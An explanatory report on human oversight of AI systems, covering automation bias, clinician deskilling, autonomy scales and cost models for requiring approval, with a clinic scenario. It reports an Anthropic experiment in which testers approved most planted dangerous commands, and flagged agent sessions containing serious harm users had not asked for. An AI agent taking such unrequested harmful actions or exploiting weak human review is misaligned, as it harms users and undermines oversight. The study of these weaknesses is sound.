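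Results varied widely around the average. The comparison is also harsh, because an organisation often doesn't know beforehand whether its staff or its AI system will do better, and choosing the winner afterwards favours whichever was lucky. Most of the experiments scored overall accuracy, but Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if she prevents rare, disastrous errors.

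Another objection is that participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that most of the research gave people no feedback on whether they had been right. There was tentative evidence of better results when people did get feedback. AI explanations were associated with gains when people had feedback and with losses when they didn't. These comparisons are between different experiments, so other differences between the experiments could explain the pattern.

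Better AI has not removed the shortfall so far. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with almost entirely new experiments from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than the better of people or AI alone ($g = -0.35$). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Experiments that gave people and AI different parts of a task had better results, but the researchers treat this as a hypothesis to test.

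### When the suggestion is wrong

To measure how well people catch errors, researchers have to look at the wrong outputs separately or produce some on purpose. Averages over right and wrong outputs can't show this.

In a 2023 experiment that Sánchez describes, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

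| Experience | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The drop overstates the harm compared with having no AI, because the left-hand column includes the benefit of correct suggestions. The study also didn't use a real AI system, and a product that was wrong in 30% of cases would be unlikely to stay in use. The figures measure ratings on the scale, not how many cancers the radiologists would have missed.

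Experience gave more protection in a smaller experiment on brain scans. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers assess 20 cases with and without AI. For scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. With so few readers, it would be risky to conclude that experts are immune to automation bias. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

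The clinic's case for referral assumed that the nurse misses one urgent message in ten, whatever the system tells her. Suppose instead that seeing the label "routine" makes her miss half of them. A referral then costs $0.4 + 9.5p$, where $p$ is the probability that the message is urgent. This is less than the cost of the routine queue only when $p > 0.042$, and less than the cost of alerting the doctor only when $p < 0.057$. The range in which referral costs least is now much narrower than the earlier one, which ran from 0.023 to 0.21, and it no longer includes the chest pain message.

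### Losing practice

Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist, described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how automation weakens operators' skills over time. Engineers automate most of a job and leave the operator to do whatever they couldn't automate and to monitor the machine, which is tiring. The operator no longer practises the skills involved but still has to step in when something goes badly wrong. Because these interventions are the hardest and operators are the least prepared for them, Bainbridge concluded that operators need more training than before. The operator in the Tempe crash had a job like this, watching for long stretches and then having only a few seconds to act.

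The best-known medical evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

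They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, and these matter more for cancer.

The researchers told The Hospitalist that they saw a real change in behaviour, but the study's design can't rule out other causes. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the two groups of patients differed and that the paper doesn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani says the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. He also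 doubts that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. They may have changed their habits instead.

A newer trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

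| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the removal differed significantly from its rate before. But the inexperienced doctors took about two years to complete the trial, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Some of them also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors didn't benefit from the AI, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose anything.

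The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. They also cite Okumura and colleagues, who found no decline in unaided detection in the three years after the AI arrived, though learning over such a long period complicates that result too. The clinic shouldn't assume that its nurses will lose their skills, but it could easily check by having them sort an occasional batch of messages without the classifier.

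### Approving an agent's actions

Nurses and radiologists judge a case that they could have judged alone, whereas someone who approves an agent's actions reviews a series of proposed steps, nearly all of which are harmless.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how people approve actions. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and its programming agent, Claude Code, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but weren't told what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the request.

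The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. An automated check stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit may explain that decline, but not why testers let more than 80% through even near the start.

The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through. Using the check and the testers together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

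Anthropic was studying its own product, and it published the result while making the automated check the default. The setting was also artificial, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing of their own at risk. People may look harder at a command that could delete their own files. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the check would have stopped in the experiment, so the comparison covers only the harmful commands they let through.

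The article doesn't mention an independent repeat of the experiment. In a post about the announcement that auto mode is now the default in Claude Code, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming actions and prefers the automated check to constant requests. He reports no test of his own and points out that the check still missed 11% of the commands.

Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, though less firmly. Its users approve 97% of permission requests, which alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is uncertain because a model graded the sessions and people who choose manual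 approval may do different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The artificial setting is unlikely to explain all of a gap as large as that between 13.6% and 89%. An organisation shouldn't count an approval button as a safeguard until it has measured how often its own staff reject bad actions. That rate is also relevant to how much autonomy an agent should have.

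### Answering first

One remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the system's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people, who had to identify the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a photo of a meal and choose a replacement. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a warning when its confidence was low. Others had a design meant to make them think. They either answered first and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

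| Group | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient, AI wrong | Followed the wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | n/a |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Designs meant to make people think | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The designs reduced over-reliance, but on meals where the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people were right about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and about 67% with the other designs. That difference may be chance, but it would explain why reducing over-reliance did little for overall accuracy. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

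Users found these designs more complex, and people who liked a design more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong. A clinic that chooses a screen by asking its nurses which they prefer could therefore end up with the less safe one. When the AI was wrong, only people who enjoy effortful thinking improved significantly on the full task of finding the ingredient and choosing the best replacement.

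Answering before seeing the AI's output also has limits that more effort won't remove. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that the person still has to make sense of a finished output afterwards, now with their own answer as an anchor. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed their own readings after seeing the AI's. When they changed only their confidence, which can happen without another look at the image, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgment.

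The main drawback of having people decide before they see the AI's output is the time it takes. If a nurse judged all 1,000 messages herself before seeing the labels, the classifier would save no work. But she has to read the referred messages anyway, so hiding their labels until she has decided adds very little work. This approach suits an agent's commands less well, because a user would have to work out each command before seeing the agent's version.

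### Fewer requests

If people stop paying attention because they get too many approval requests, sending fewer should help. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped 17% of dangerous commands early on and 5% later. Suppose the number of requests caused the whole decline, and sending fewer would keep people at 17%. Sending fewer would then stop more dangerous actions as long as the remaining requests covered at least 30% of those actions, since $0.05/0.17 \approx 0.29$. The experiment didn't test this directly, and a catch rate of 17% is still very poor.

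People may pay more attention when asked to approve a whole plan than a single action. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Part of the difference may be that people often reject a plan because they want a different one, rather than because they see a danger. Still, a receptionist can judge "move Mrs Hill's scan to Thursday and offer her old slot to the waiting list" more easily than five separate calendar commands.

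But some actions then go ahead without anyone seeing them, so the clinic has to decide which ones are harmless enough. A sensible plan can also contain a wrong step. If the agent picks the wrong Mrs Hill and the approval request leaves out her date of birth, the receptionist has no way to notice the mistake.

### Planted test cases

A clinic can copy Anthropic's experiment to test its own reviewers. It could add invented emergency messages labeled "routine" to the nurse's queue and count how many she catches. Ordinary records can't provide this figure, because nobody knows about the errors that both she and the classifier missed.

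A useful estimate takes many planted cases. If the nurse catches 18 out of 20, her true rate could be between about 68% and 99%. A hundred cases would narrow the range to roughly 82% to 95%, but at two minutes each they would take her more than three hours. Staff who feel tricked may resent the tests or learn to recognise the fakes. The clinic also has to make sure no planted message leads to a real ambulance or a cancelled appointment.

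Planted cases might improve reviewers' work as well as measure it. They give immediate feedback, which most of the experiments in the meta-analysis lacked. They would also counter the effect of a long run of correct outputs, like the one Dratsch and colleagues used to build trust. Anthropic's experiment can't show whether this works, because it tested each person only once. Too many planted errors could teach nurses to distrust a classifier that is usually right.

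### Time and authority to refuse

A reviewer who spots an error also needs the time and authority to act on it. If the clinic uses the referral band for a nurse who misses one urgent message in ten, it sends her 350 messages a day. Reading them at two minutes each would take almost 12 hours. A single nurse on an eight-hour shift would have about 82 seconds per message, and the easiest way to save time is to agree with the label. To allow two minutes per message, the clinic would have to pay for another half-time nurse.

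Authority is harder to provide. In Science Media Centre Spain's collection of comments on the Polish study, Allan Tucker describes the pressure on an expert who may have to defend overruling an AI system if the decision turns out badly. Agreeing can look like the safer choice. Suppose a nurse expects three times as much blame for wrongly overruling the classifier as for wrongly going along with it. If $q$ is her estimate of the chance that the classifier is wrong, overruling it is the safer choice for her only when

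$$q > 3(1-q) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > 0.75$$

She would leave a message in the routine queue even if she thought the label was probably wrong. For the patient's sake, she should act if there is even a 5% chance that it's wrong. Better calibration or a clearer display wouldn't change her decision, because the problem is what happens to her afterwards.

The clinic could say in writing that nurses may overrule the classifier without a manager's permission. It could also review cases where a nurse wrongly agreed with the classifier as closely as cases where she overruled it. It should ask for a reason either every time or never, since a form that appears only when a nurse disagrees gives her a small incentive to agree. If nurses overrule the classifier more often, doctors will get more needless alerts.

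## Degrees of autonomy from advice to unsupervised action

At the clinic, a nurse decides what to do about each message the classifier flags, but the agent can cancel appointments without anyone's approval. A single label such as "autonomous" would fit only the agent. Engineers and psychologists have been drawing up scales of autonomy since the 1970s. They differ mostly because they measure different things, such as who may decide, which parts of the work the machine does, where it can operate, or what remains for the user to do.

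### The right to decide

Anand Rao of the consultancy PwC divides AI into assisted, augmented and autonomous intelligence in *AI*, an undated Insurance Thought Leadership article. People alone hold the decision rights in assisted intelligence, share them with the machine in augmented intelligence, and leave them to the machine in autonomous intelligence. Assisted intelligence helps people do the same tasks faster or better, while augmented intelligence changes the task itself. Rao's example of augmented intelligence is a client project in which an AI system generated 200,000 scenarios for launching a service, which let managers see how the outcome depended on their assumptions. He expects autonomous intelligence where people have come to trust the machine, or where decisions are so fast that involving a person is a liability, as in automated trading.

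By this definition, a machine can act without being autonomous. Rao counts factory robots as assisted intelligence because they carry out tasks on people's behalf. If a patient writes "Please cancel the blood test at nine", the agent only carries out the patient's decision. If a patient with two appointments writes "please cancel" and the agent picks one, the agent has made a decision, even though the command it sends to the calendar may be the same.

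The classifier is harder to place. Officially it only advises, because a nurse can change any label. She does decide about the 140 messages a day that it flags, but the other 860 go into the routine queue, where nobody looks at them until their turn, so in practice the classifier's label determines that those patients wait. Advice that takes effect unless somebody objects is part of the decision. The clinic would therefore have to apply Rao's terms separately to flagged messages, routine messages and cancellations.

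### Ten levels and four functions

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, drew up a finer scale while studying remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Their table filled three pages, and later authors usually shorten it to something like this:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, so the person does the whole task |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
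| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

An agent that waits for the patient to say yes before cancelling an appointment is at level 5. One that texts "We'll cancel your cardiology appointment at noon unless you reply" is at level 6, and one that cancels and then sends a confirmation is at level 7. Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when patients don't reply. If 30% never answer, their appointments all stay in the calendar at level 5 and are all cancelled at level 6.

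Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person finds out. The difference is worth recording because a patient can't undo a cancellation they don't know about. The classifier is at level 4 for flagged messages, where it suggests a label to the nurse, and around level 8 for routine ones, where she learns what it did only if she checks.

MITRE, a US research organisation, summarises a shorter, five-level scale by Endsley and Kiris (1995). The scale also separates a system that needs a person's agreement ("consensual AI") from one whose actions a person can only veto ("monitored AI").

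A single number for a whole task can still hide differences in autonomy between its parts. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore gives separate levels to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The clinic's system then has four levels instead of one.

| Function | Sorting messages | Cancelling appointments |
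|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High: software collects every message | High: the agent reads the message and the calendar |
| Analysing it | High: the classifier scores the message | High: the agent works out which booking the patient means |
| Choosing an action | Low for flagged messages, high for routine ones | High: the agent decides whether to cancel |
| Carrying it out | Low for flagged messages, since a nurse calls the patient | High: the agent changes the calendar and texts the patient |

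The profile makes it easier to see where a person could step in. The clinic could leave three of the functions in the right-hand column as they are and have a receptionist choose the action. She would need to see the patient's message as well as the agent's conclusion, because otherwise a wrong analysis would lead her to a wrong choice.

### Driving levels and the operational design domain

These scales leave out the conditions in which a machine can work. SAE J3016, the engineering standard for automated driving, includes them. It has six levels:

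- At level 0 a person drives, though the car may give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency.
- At level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at level 2 with both, while the driver keeps watching the road.
- At level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when it asks.
- At level 4 the car also deals with its own failures, for instance by stopping somewhere safe.
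- At level 5 it can do this wherever a human driver could drive.

Below level 5, automation works only within an operational design domain, the conditions for which the manufacturer designed it, such as area, type of road, speed, weather and time of day. A level means little unless the domain is also specified, because a shuttle that follows one campus road at walking pace and a taxi that covers a whole city day and night can both be level 4.

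The driving levels fit the clinic only loosely. A classifier that only flags messages resembles a level 0 warning light. The agent would be at roughly level 3 if a receptionist had to be ready to take over, and roughly level 4 if it could handle a failure alone by leaving the booking in place and telling the patient that staff will call.

The idea of a domain carries over better. The clinic might design its agent for requests from adult patients where one booking fits the request and the calendar has updated within the last minute. The clinic would also need to set operating limits, which define what the agent may do without approval. These limits can be narrower than the domain. For example, the agent might be able to cancel a patient's operation, but the clinic might reserve that decision for a person.

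A domain protects people only if the system, or somebody watching it, notices when conditions fall outside that domain. A car can easily measure its speed and location. The clinic's agent can check how old its calendar data are, but it may not be able to tell that a message from a patient's account was sent by her daughter. A domain written for a single car would miss problems like the backlog of Waymo's requests during the San Francisco power cut, so an operator also needs conditions for the whole fleet.

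### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as how far its designers intend it to work without the user's involvement, and names each level after the role left to the user. The example in the right-hand column is a patient who asks the clinic's agent to reschedule a scan.

| Level | User's role | Division of work | Moving the scan |
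|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs, and the agent helps on request | The patient searches the calendar, and the agent suggests times when she asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can edit the agent's work or take over | The agent drafts a plan, which the patient changes before booking part of it herself |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads but asks for preferences and knowledge | The agent asks what days suit her, then finds a slot |
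| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs consent | The agent picks Thursday at ten and asks for a yes |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off | The agent moves the scan, and the patient sees the new time in her records |

The agent asks a consultant for input that can still shape its choice, while it asks an approver to accept or reject what it has already chosen. Asking for approval therefore takes less of the patient's time but also makes less use of what she knows.

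In this scheme, the user is whoever made the original request, which can be another AI agent. At the clinic, it is usually the patient. If a receptionist approves a cancellation that the patient never sees, a human has approved it, but the patient is still only an observer. No role clearly fits a patient whose agent cancels without asking but lets the patient undo it, because an observer can only switch the agent off.

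The same term can mean different things in different autonomy scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, includes one by Morris and colleagues in which the "consultant" is the AI, available when a person calls on it, whereas for Feng and colleagues the consultant is the person. A contract that promised "consultant-level autonomy" could mean either.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates whether an agent may take part in an action from how independently it may proceed. The clinic's agent, for example, could be allowed to handle cancelled operations, but only up to the point where a person approves them. The scheme's highest level covers agents that can delegate limited authority to other agents. The clinic would need to consider this if its agent used another company's booking agent, since a limit on one does not automatically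 apply to the other.

### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from an agent's capability and the environment it works in. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on the economic effects of generative AI, and the agent has the same model, tools and computer at every level of autonomy. At level 1, the user plans the research and the agent suggests searches. At level 5, the agent plans the research, analyses data and writes the report without further input from the user. They distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy.

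According to *Defining AI Agents*, Morris and colleagues link higher autonomy to advances in capability. This is compatible with treating autonomy as the developer's choice if capability only sets an upper limit on how much autonomy an agent can use well. A developer can require a strong model to ask before every step, and Feng and colleagues point out that a weak one may work alone on a narrow task.

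Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence that capability isn't the whole explanation. It measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in early October 2025 and over 45 minutes by early January 2026. The rise was steady, without jumps when new models came out. However, the users and their tasks were also changing, and the figure fell somewhat after mid-January. Throughout the period, half of all turns lasted about 45 seconds or less.

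Feng and colleagues' proposal for measuring autonomy fits awkwardly with their claim. In the web edition of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they suggest first testing an agent without any help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. Otherwise, the testers add approvals, then consultation, and so on until it passes. The amount of help it needed determines its level.

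Suppose the clinic's agent can ask for approval before it cancels an appointment but normally doesn't, and it handles 85% of test requests correctly on its own. If the test requires a success rate of 80%, the agent is at level 5. If the test requires 95%, the agent fails on its own but might pass when a tester approves or rejects each cancellation, which would put it at level 4. It would still cancel patients' appointments without asking, so the test can rate an agent as less autonomous just because it makes too many mistakes on its own.

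An agent also needs some capability to limit its own actions. At the approver level, it has to recognise which actions need approval, which Feng and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. A developer can still impose low autonomy on almost any model with checks outside the model, like those Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested. Allowing high autonomy is just as easy, but it doesn't make the agent better at the job.

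### Objections to a single scale

Bradshaw and colleagues objected in 2013 to treating autonomy as a single quantity. They distinguished self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. An agent that may cancel bookings without asking, but often picks the wrong one, has high self-directedness and low self-sufficiency. On a single scale of autonomy, it could get the same score as a reliable agent with the same permissions, which would hide the risk that it cancels the wrong booking.

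Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, argued in 2020 that high automation and high human control can coexist. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, by contrast, the machine's share of the decision grows as the person's shrinks. A digital camera sets the focus and exposure, while the photographer composes the picture, sees a preview and can override the settings. The clinic could similarly offer an app that shows a patient three free slots. She picks one, the agent handles the calendar, the waiting list and the messages, and she has a day to undo the change. She has more control than she would have had on the phone, even though the software does more of the work.

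The camera example works because the photographer and the camera make different decisions. The four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues can describe that arrangement, so the example is a stronger argument against assigning one level to a whole system than against using levels at all. Human control and automation still conflict in some individual decisions, such as when a car has to brake within a second and cannot wait for its driver to agree. People also may not use the control they are given. The testers in Anthropic's approval experiment could stop any command, but they let most of the dangerous ones through.

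Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, make a more practical objection. After twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, they found that models of this kind were little use in predicting how well people would perform. They would rather give designers knowledge that reflects the details of a particular system.

Some evidence does support separate levels of automation for separate functions. In an experiment reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), the effects depended on which part of a simulated control task the computer took over. People benefited most when it carried out the chosen actions, but they recovered less well if that automation then failed. Still, this was a laboratory task, and Jamieson and Skraaning want research to move from artificial situations to the problems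 designers face in real workplaces.

Autonomy scales look more useful as a shared vocabulary than for predicting performance. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts Feng and colleagues' five roles and cites the driving levels as an example of a scale that regulation can be based on. For its own planning, the clinic would learn more from a short description of who makes each kind of decision, in what conditions, and what a person can see, stop or undo.

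### What experienced users do

Users also influence how much autonomy an agent has. At the time of Anthropic's study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could switch to approving everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions.

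Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This interpretation is plausible, so automatic approval is not proof that nobody is watching.

But the comparison doesn't show that experience caused the change. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in those five months averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have differed from other users from the start. Anthropic adds that heavy users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

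The figures also don't measure how many harmful actions people stopped. Suppose 10 of 1,000 turns contain a harmful action and users interrupt 90 turns, an interruption rate of 9%. If they interrupt at random, they will stop about one of the ten harmful actions. If they are watching closely, they could stop all ten and interrupt the other 80 turns for other reasons.

Users' reasons for interrupting don't settle this either. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of interruptions by reason. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had enough help to continue alone.

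The agent's own stops are another form of oversight. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. In Feng and colleagues' terms, it treated the user as a consultant more often than as an approver. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may still ask needless questions or fail to stop when it should.

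Many users had loosened the old setting before Anthropic made its automated check the default. By June 2026, 62% had either bypassed permissions or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can run programs and delete files. A developer's choice of autonomy level may therefore not last long once users can change it.

The pattern may not carry over to a clinic. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, often before anyone else uses it. A receptionist looking at the calendar would see a valid cancellation and couldn't tell from it that the patient meant the other appointment. She would also have very little time to interrupt, because a single command cancels the booking and a text to the patient follows. Unless the agent pauses before sending that command, it is operating at level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, however closely she watches.

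## Criteria for setting the limits of autonomy

Eight criteria affect whether the clinic's agent should cancel appointments without approval. A scale of autonomy describes what the agent does alone, but it doesn't settle that question.

| Criterion | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Error rate | How often an unapproved action goes wrong, and how much there is for a reviewer to catch |
| Severity | How much an uncaught error costs, and so how poor a reviewer can be and still be worth having |
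| Reversibility | Whether the clinic can check after the action instead of before it |
| Time until someone notices | How often the agent repeats an error before anyone stops it |
| Time available | Whether a person can answer before the chance to act has passed |
| Whether a person can judge the case | Whether approval adds information or only delay |
| Correlated errors across copies | Whether errors arrive one at a time or all at once |
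| Who answers for harm | Who has a reason to prevent errors, and who owes the patient an explanation and compensation |

The criteria affect each other. For instance, whether a cancellation is reversible depends on how soon the patient notices it. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that an early irreversible step also limits what an agent can correct later, and that agents usually leave no record of the assumptions they made before acting. The clinic's log should therefore include the assumption ("only one booking found for Tuesday") as well as the cancellation.

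Suppose a fault makes the agent cancel two wrong appointments a day. Two patients are affected if a receptionist spots it on the first day, but about 30 are if the clinic finds out only when patients turn up three weeks later. Taking people out of the process tends to delay discovery. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* makes this point about automated eye screening, where removing the clinician lets more patients have the test but ends the continual feedback.

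A person's ability to judge a case depends on what they can see. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, note that anyone can see when a shovel is broken, and that radiologists learn to recognise when a patient's breathing has spoiled an MRI image. AI systems rarely give such signs of failure, so users often have little besides the system's overall accuracy to judge by. A receptionist can still check a cancellation against the patient's message, but she can't check whether a rash needs a doctor today, so her approval of a decision about the rash would be worth very little.

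Correlation between errors matters because many clinics may use the same software. Suppose 500 clinics together process 10,000 cancellations a day with an error rate of 1%. If the errors are independent, there will be about 100 a day, and each clinic can correct its own. If faulty updates instead cause the software to cancel the wrong appointment every time on one day in a hundred, the average is the same, but on that day 10,000 patients are affected and the clinics get more calls than they can answer. The developer can reduce this risk by releasing each update to a few clinics first.

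### When approval is worth requiring

Let $e$ be the share of actions that are wrong, $L$ the cost of an error, $c$ the share of errors that reviewers catch and $r$ the cost of reviewing one action. Without approval, errors cost $eL$ per action on average. With approval, the clinic pays for the review and for the errors that get through, or $r + e(1-c)L$. Approval is cheaper when

$$e\,c\,L > r$$

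Suppose 1% of the agent's cancellations are wrong, each wrong one wastes 200 minutes of staff and patient time, and a receptionist takes half a minute to review a request. If she catches a fraction $c$ of the errors, her reviews save time overall only when $0.01 \times c \times 200 > 0.5$, so she has to catch more than 25% of them.

In Anthropic's experiment with programmers, testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. A receptionist with that catch rate would spend 500 minutes reviewing 1,000 requests to save 272 minutes. At a catch rate of 80%, an invented figure, the same 500 minutes of review would save 1,600.

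The 25% applies only to these figures. If an error wasted 2,000 minutes instead of 200, a reviewer would need to catch only 2.5% of errors, so even very poor review would be worthwhile. If an error still wasted 200 minutes but the agent made only one in 1,000 actions, the required share would be 250%, so approval would take more time than it saved even with a perfect reviewer.

Reviewers also block some correct actions. If the receptionist wrongly rejects 2% of them and each rejection wastes 10 minutes, this adds an average of about 0.2 minutes per request. She then has to catch 35% of the errors for review to break even.

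The clinic can often do better by requiring approval only for the riskiest actions. Suppose it can identify a tenth of the cancellations that contains half of the errors, such as those for patients with several bookings. The error rate in that tenth is 5%, so a reviewer needs to catch only 5% of the errors for review to be worthwhile. The error rate in the remaining cancellations is about 0.56%, so the reviewer would need to catch 45%. A receptionist who catches 13.6% of errors should therefore review only the riskiest tenth.

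### When reviewers catch too little

An agent shouldn't necessarily act alone just because reviewers catch too few errors. The inequality compares only two arrangements, and both may be bad. Suppose each cancellation the agent handles saves a receptionist 1.5 minutes. The table adds invented figures for other arrangements and leaves out the receptionist's own mistakes.

| Arrangement | Minutes saved | Cost of errors and review | Net gain per action |
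|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acts alone | 1.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Approval, 13.6% of errors caught | 1.5 | 2.2 | −0.7 |
| Approval, 80% of errors caught | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Agent acts alone, patients can undo | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Agent drafts the reply, receptionist changes the calendar | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| No agent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Letting the agent act alone is better than requiring approval when reviewers catch 13.6% of errors, but not using the agent is better than either. The clinic could also improve the review, for instance by showing the patient's message next to the proposed cancellation. The undo button is the best option here because it cuts the average time lost to an error from 200 minutes to 30, assuming that most patients notice a wrong cancellation in time.

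Drafts prevent errors only if the person does some of the work that would reveal them. A receptionist who looks up the booking herself will probably notice that there are two bookings. If the agent prepares the whole change and she only presses "send", the draft is in effect an approval request, and she may catch just as few errors.

### Where expected cost breaks down

These calculations are least reliable for rare disasters. Suppose each action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of wiping the clinic's whole calendar, which would waste a million minutes. That adds 10 minutes to the expected time lost per action, five times as much as all the ordinary errors add. Yet a trial of 5,000 actions would have a 95% chance of including no such accident, so the clinic would probably leave the risk out of its calculation.

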